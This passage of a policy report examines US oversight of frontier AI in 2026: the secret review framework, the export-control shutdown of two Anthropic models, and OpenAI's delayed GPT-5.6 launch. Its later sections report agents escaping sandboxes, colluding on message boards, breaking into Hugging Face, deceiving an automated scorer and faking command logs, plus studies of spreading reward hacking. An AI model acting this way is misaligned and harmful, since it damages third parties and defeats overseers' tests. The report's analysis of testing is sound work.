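Smaller developers complain that the secrecy helps their larger competitors. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are mostly the big ones. A firm that was not briefed has to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms, and customers may come to prefer models that look "government-approved". The advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it sounds, because less advanced developers are likely to fall outside the framework and avoid its delays, and even the companies at the August meeting left without clear definitions. A small company approaching the frontier for the first time would have the strongest complaint.

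### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics from quite different political camps have called the system "de facto licensing". Their main evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to take its two best models offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the general release followed on 9 July.

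The request therefore seems to have delayed the full launch by 13 days. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a law firm's analysis, argues more generally that national security scrutiny and harm to a company's reputation may make participation nearly mandatory. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk in its model (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

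The label is largely justified for GPT-5.6, because its developer waited for the government's agreement before releasing the model widely. But this happened before the framework was finished, and while the developer faced the possible use of a separate legal power, so it doesn't show that officials now approve every frontier model. Senator Bernie Sanders drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the order's text, calling it voluntary and saying it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Both criticisms can be true, since a government with no routine power to require tests can still put heavy pressure on a particular company.

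An informal approval system is in some ways worse for developers than a formal one, because a licence normally comes with written requirements and some way to appeal. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert hiring, and called the process "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The August framework could have fixed this for the companies in it, but the confusion in September suggests it had not yet done so.

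### The dispute over secrecy

The case for keeping the benchmark secret is fairly strong. Attackers could learn from a published list of tests which capabilities worry the government, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. Voluntary cooperation also depends on companies trusting officials with valuable secrets. A light process can keep up with new models better than formal rulemaking, which can take longer than the gap between models. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the order as a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security.

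These arguments are much weaker for the framework as a whole. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That does not explain why the framework is being withheld. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that some details must stay classified because they could help someone plan a cyberattack, but he sees no such risk in publishing the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. He argues that evaluations are partly meant to give people a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which a secret process cannot do.

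In September, more than two dozen organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity, asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Five Democratic senators had already written to ask what standards the government used to evaluate models. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, seeking the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it (Protect Democracy, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*). In a motion filed the same day, it told the court that the agencies had not substantively responded (Protect Democracy, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,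 2026) reported that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it.

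## June 2026: an export-control order takes two released models offline

Trump's order of 2 June contained no penalty for developers that stayed out of the voluntary review. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under a separate law that controls exports of sensitive technology. Anthropic had already released both models, and it shut them down for all customers worldwide within hours.

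### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 did not have the cybersecurity safeguards, and at first only Project Glasswing partners could use it.

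Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, though the British institute made progress towards one in a short first round. Anthropic wrote at the time that it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, a claim that comes only from the company's side.

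On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic about a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

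Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. According to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick in person, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

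In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under export control, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model, since they could vet a short list of companies but not the general public.

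On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government testing. Anthropic presented these as an expansion of its existing voluntary work. But Lutnick's letter first easing the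 controls had already listed a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic therefore made at least part of its promise while the government was still keeping Anthropic's best public model off the market.

### What officials and Anthropic said about the cause

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) relates in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that officials turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

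Another official told reporters that Anthropic had shown "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the full cyber abilities of the more powerful version. Several of its sources said officials had made clear to Anthropic that they saw the launch as the first test of Trump's June order. Another official, quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. In the letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

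These reasons are compatible, since a bypass matters more if hostile services can use it before defenders are ready. But the reasons imply different conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic could fix a faulty safeguard in days, but it could do little to improve federal agencies' network security.

Anthropic disputed both the seriousness of the finding and the claim that it had refused to act. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the demonstration had found only a small number of minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. In Anthropic's later, more systematic tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model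 Kimi K2.7.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had given no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source said Anthropic had never refused to fix a problem. Officials complained that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. The source denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

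Anthropic has published better evidence than officials have on how serious the finding was. It named the models it had compared, while officials published no technical findings. It also wrote that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". However, Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and it is the only source for CAISI's view. A method that exposes minor flaws in a demonstration might also expose worse ones if attackers had more time with it. Amazon's involvement makes the warning harder to dismiss as a rival's trick, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

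The two sides' accounts of the alleged refusal may conflict less than they seem to. Both are consistent with officials asking for a shutdown and Anthropic not agreeing immediately. Officials regarded that as putting the product ahead of safety. Anthropic could reasonably have wanted evidence before withdrawing a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### How an export law applied to a chatbot

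The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which collected developers' reports under Biden, runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil is treated as having exported it to the country the person comes from. This is called a "deemed export". Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

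The bureau normally changes its controls through public rules. It can act faster by privately sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for particular transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the letters as a fairly regular way to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to specific buyers. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national in the world.

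Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military intelligence service, or serve a military intelligence purpose, in countries such as China and Russia.

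Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the military intelligence concern some factual basis. But the military intelligence rule covers particular countries, while the order required licences for people of every nationality, including a Canadian programmer at an American company. The firm knew of no precedent for using the rule this way.

On 18 June, Members of Congress (2026) from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in the same section of the act as the emerging technology power. They included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, the leaders of the 2024 House task force on AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary. He explained that "is informed" letters do not always go through the licence application process,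 in which the State, Defense and Energy departments take part. That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not establish whether Commerce had met the conditions attached to the emerging technology power.

The government had also never treated remote use of a model as an export before. When someone uses Fable 5, they send text to computers that Anthropic controls and receive text back. The model's weights never leave those computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Businesses have relied since then on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in late June. Biden's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 extended controls to model weights, but not to the use of a model through its developer's service. Trump's Commerce Department announced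 in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau explicit authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both took the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked this authority. That is good evidence of how people understood the law, though Congress sometimes passes a bill to confirm a power an agency arguably already has.

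Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still found the government's position plausible. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If software for cyberattacks is such an item, an answer that helps someone build it might be an export even if the model itself is not transferred. But most questions people ask a chatbot have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. The legal case therefore depends heavily on the same disputed facts about the bypass.

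On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*), had built its platform on Fable 5. It asked the court to cancel and block the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored international access, so neither side would have a court ruling to rely on if Commerce sent a similar letter to another developer.

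### Whether the Pentagon dispute played a part

Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon gives some reason to ask whether officials wanted to punish the company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly directed the department to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The administration also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

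Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about those measures. In San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called them "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she described the government's record justifying the measures as "slim". According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, she also wrote that officials had wanted to "make a public example" of the company.

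On 25 September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different statute, holding that Hegseth had stayed within his powers under both that statute and the Constitution. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

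Neither ruling concerned the export order, which a different department issued under different laws. Some evidence does suggest a connection between the order and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Officials also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But Commerce lifted the controls in under three weeks, and the White House soon asked OpenAI, which had a deal with the Pentagon, to hold back a model too. The quarrel may well have made officials quicker to distrust Anthropic, but the public evidence does not show that they would have left another company alone.

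### OpenAI limits a launch at the government's request

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request, after showing officials its plans and the models' abilities. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the request came from the White House offices for cyber and science policy. Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

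OpenAI's published tests suggest why officials might have been cautious. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not produce a complete working attack on its own in those tests, and OpenAI rated it below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety policy. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

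The company complied with the request but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company hoped that cooperating would lead to a wider release within weeks and to a "repeatable process" for future models.

The reports differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part, while Axios and Bloomberg reported that the government approved the partners. If officials could reject a partner, they had considerable control over who could use an American commercial product, although no public rule gave them that power.

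Anthropic's customers lost a model they had already started to build on, while OpenAI's customers only had to wait for a new one. Officials can therefore do much less damage by raising concerns before a launch than afterwards, which is one of the better arguments for regular testing before release.

### A voluntary review with export controls behind it

In his July testimony, Kessler made explicit a threat that developers had previously had to infer. Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's executive order (S&P Global, 2026).

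A developer would have trouble finding out how to avoid such restrictions. The House members who wrote to Lutnick asked what standard he had applied, what would lead him to lift the controls, who would decide, and whether the same ability existed in models he had not restricted. Even after the partial exemption of 26 June, it was unclear how Anthropic had satisfied the department. Anthropic could formally apply for licences, but it got its models back online through private talks. No judge or independent panel examined the evidence.

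Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion of its safeguards accurately, the government's testers and the officials who imposed the order may have reached quite different conclusions about the same model. CAISI's findings, which would help settle this, are not public.

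The episode also supports doubts that the government needs a testing law to deal with an emergency. Commerce used existing powers to act three days after the launch, on the same day that officials first raised the problem with Anthropic. If a model really did give attackers a dangerous new capability, that speed would be valuable, and a slower process with hearings and appeals might do more harm than good.

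However, officials acted fast because Amazon had warned them. Its researchers happened to examine the model, and no rule required the company to report what they found. The government had tested the model itself before the launch and had not stopped the release. Commerce also had to rely on Anthropic to obey an order whose legal basis was open to challenge.

Export controls would do little against some other dangers. The order applied to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. A company that checked its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to attack American systems. If a developer's American staff ran a dangerous agent on the company's own computers, no foreign user would be involved, and the bureau would quite possibly have no export to license.

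Anthropic argued during the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a clear, fair and transparent process. Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay days before the order, which called for outside assessment of a model's risks and protection against political favouritism. The company had an obvious reason to prefer written rules once the shutdown had begun, but it was asking Congress to give the government a permanent power to stop Anthropic's own products.

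## Summer 2026: what AI agents did, and what tests before release can show about them

The government's June order against Anthropic responded to what hostile people might do with a model. In July, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into another company's systems, although nobody had told them to. The same month, an agent in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Both incidents happened during tests of how well the models could hack, and neither began with a hostile user.

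### Why a single test is a weak guide to an agent

A chatbot's output depends mostly on the model, its filters and the user's request. An agent's behavior also depends on its tools, its permissions, how long it can work and whether it can reach other agents. Testers have to set these conditions before they start, but after release each customer chooses its own.

After the July break-in, OpenAI measured how much such conditions matter. It built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its assigned task during a hacking exercise. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running the model with the software and standing instructions of Codex, its coding product, could cut the rate to less than 1% of what it was with the plainer instructions OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. A result from one set-up can therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred in another.

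Many agents on the market come from companies that did not make the underlying model. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which describes 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, reports that most of them add a layer of software to a model from a frontier developer, usually OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It concludes that this makes reliable evaluation difficult because no single company is clearly responsible for the whole product. A government tester who examines a new model before release cannot examine the products that customers will later build with it.

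Models and their safeguards can also change after a test. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 about three weeks after launch, so earlier attacks on its safeguards had tested a slightly different product. The classifier was meant to make the model safer, but a developer can also add a tool or relax a filter.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a particular software flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that would normally block such work. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the public internet.

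The isolation failed when the agents got online through a flaw in a shared internal service. They found login credentials that people had left exposed and entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had replaced the affected credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

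At OpenAI's invitation, two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research then spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched in these experiments never used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% took part.

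The agents mainly tried to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that they accidentally made 30 to 40% of its tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any task. However, they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they started looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

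OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were more interested in learning how the scorer worked. The two accounts differ partly in emphasis, since Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, lists finding solutions among the agents' other reasons in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A test of one agent working alone could not have shown this.

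These findings have some unusual limits. OpenAI chose the dates to be examined, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also pointed out that the period was narrow. The seven questions that OpenAI and METR agreed on did not cover the company's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but it acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. The transcripts were so long that the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it. The number of messages and the break-in itself are well supported, but the details about motive are less certain.

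### The warnings inside OpenAI

According to OpenAI, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on shared infrastructure in May, before the attack. Later that month an internal team saw such messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service to communicate, and the on-call responders advised staff that they did not need to stop the run.

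On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board.

OpenAI only realised what had happened after another alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking its own research infrastructure. By then Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection on 20 July and the public a day later. It has since acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

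The company therefore had evidence of the problem more than a month before the break-in. But it had no firm rule about when staff had to stop an experiment, and its leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered. Another test of the model's hacking skill would not have fixed either problem.

### Whether a review tied to release would have reached these agents

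METR attributed about 95% of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI never intended to release the model, and only a small number of employees used it. The 30-day review in Trump's June order depends on a planned release, so it did not cover this model. The published descriptions of CAISI's agreements also concern access before and after public release. OpenAI could have offered the model to either process, but the public terms contained no request to do so.

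The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose abilities OpenAI had shown to officials before the limited launch in June. Sol's general release came the day after the new message board appeared. Officials reviewing Sol as a product for customers would have had little reason to examine how hundreds of agents behaved together on impossible tasks with reduced safeguards. Officials can therefore assess a released model competently and still miss this kind of danger completely.

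Biden's reporting duty might have come closer, because it applied from training onward and covered security as well as test results. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. If the research model's training exceeded the 10^26 threshold, the Commerce Department could have learned that the model existed and how OpenAI was protecting it. But the duty did not require companies to report their agents' daily actions, and a quarterly notice would have come far too late to stop them.

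A rule that covered internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own models, would close part of the gap, but it would have to apply early. OpenAI's agents first used improvised message boards during training, before there was a finished model to test. A review that began when a company put a model to work on its own code or research could still have come too late. It would make more sense to set requirements for the environment in which a company first gives a powerful model tools, whether or not the model is ever meant for sale.

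### A government test with the same problem

Outside testers can lose control of agents too. On 28 July the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving a system used for a hacking test. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, a common practice for measuring a model's full ability.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models in 122 runs. In ten of these, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of an alert,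 but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

Difficult tasks and faulty instructions played a part here as well. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The testers had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone, because they had not thought such instructions necessary.

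Both models were already in use by then, and the institute had helped test the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, before launch. Those tests mainly checked whether a person could get the model to do something harmful. The July runs showed what an agent might do without being asked, at least with its filters off. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere, and the institute reported no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

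The two incidents also complicate the case for requiring more tests, because a law that did so without safeguards or containment standards could lead to more break-ins. On 29 July another evaluator, Irregular, told OpenAI about an incident during its hacking tests of OpenAI's models. The British institute now plans to restrict internet access, watch tests while they run, and check beforehand that agents can solve each task as intended.

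### How agents behave in groups

The Hugging Face attack was a single event with many causes. Two studies from November 2026 tested more systematically whether agents behave differently around other agents, and both found large effects.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore had to accept a failing mark or report the fault.

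Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and let them read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

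In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of other agents. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheaters after three further rounds from 30% to 12%.

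Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an older Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of developers may depend on the task. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of the experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat. The study therefore gives strong evidence that cheating can spread, but little evidence about how often it starts in real workplaces.

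*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined a less obvious kind of failure. The researchers asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The researchers repeated each set-up about 30 times on five Claude models and compared how many cases the programs caught.

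When teams of Mythos Preview agents wrote the programs, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than when one Mythos agent wrote them. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer that tests a team on one task and finds almost no problem could therefore miss a large problem on another.

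In the sepsis task, most of the gap came from agents leaving the safety of the whole program to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. This explanation fit the news task less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for overall safety, with authority to change anyone's work.

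Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and deliberately gave the agents conflicting goals. A team that missed more sepsis cases also saved more money, so it had made a different trade-off, not broken a rule. In a real hospital, doctors and regulators would also check the software. Even with these limits, the study makes it hard to defend a safety report based only on tests of a model working alone when the developer plans to sell it for use in teams of agents.

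### Whether agents act differently because they are in a test

A test is a useful guide only if the agent behaves similarly outside it. The agents in the Hugging Face case knew OpenAI was scoring them and changed their behaviour to suit what they thought the scorer would see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had made the record show one command while the computer ran another. These were small trials, and METR saw no sign that agents had used this method to hide anything important.

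The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors rely on. But a government that accepted an automated pass mark as proof of safety would be relying on the kind of scoring these agents were trying to manipulate.

It is less clear whether agents behave better when they recognise a test, which would undermine testing before release the most. Neither July incident is evidence of this, since the agents behaved badly during tests. An agent might also behave worse in a test. If it mistakes the real internet for part of the exercise, it might do things to real people that it would not do in ordinary use. The British institute has not settled whether its agents understood that their targets were real, and describes the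 evidence so far as mixed. Reading an agent's written reasoning helps, but Vaid notes that it can leave out the actual causes of a model's behaviour.

### What earlier tests of agents found

Testing has nevertheless found serious flaws in agents, and developers have fixed them. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and use services such as Google Drive (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). Before the launch, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on its safeguards. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers used the findings to fix the agent before release.

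The British institute had been testing OpenAI's biological safeguards since May, with meetings about once a week. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters in response. The testers had access to unreleased prototypes and could switch off individual protections, which no outside attacker could do.

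CAISI looked at a different danger, that an attacker could take over the agent while someone was using it. The centre had early access, but it found two previously unknown flaws later, while testing the released system. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

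This is the best public example of voluntary testing working well, although the account comes from OpenAI. It also shows the limits of a deadline tied to release. CAISI's experts at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers and learned otherwise only after further analysis. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work with testers can yield more than a single evaluation before launch.

There is still no agreed way to test agents. In January 2026 CAISI asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agent systems, with comments due by 9 March, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* explains that agents share some weaknesses with ordinary software but also face distinct security challenges. The request did not require anyone to test agents, but it could eventually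 lead to common methods, which would make companies' results easier to compare.

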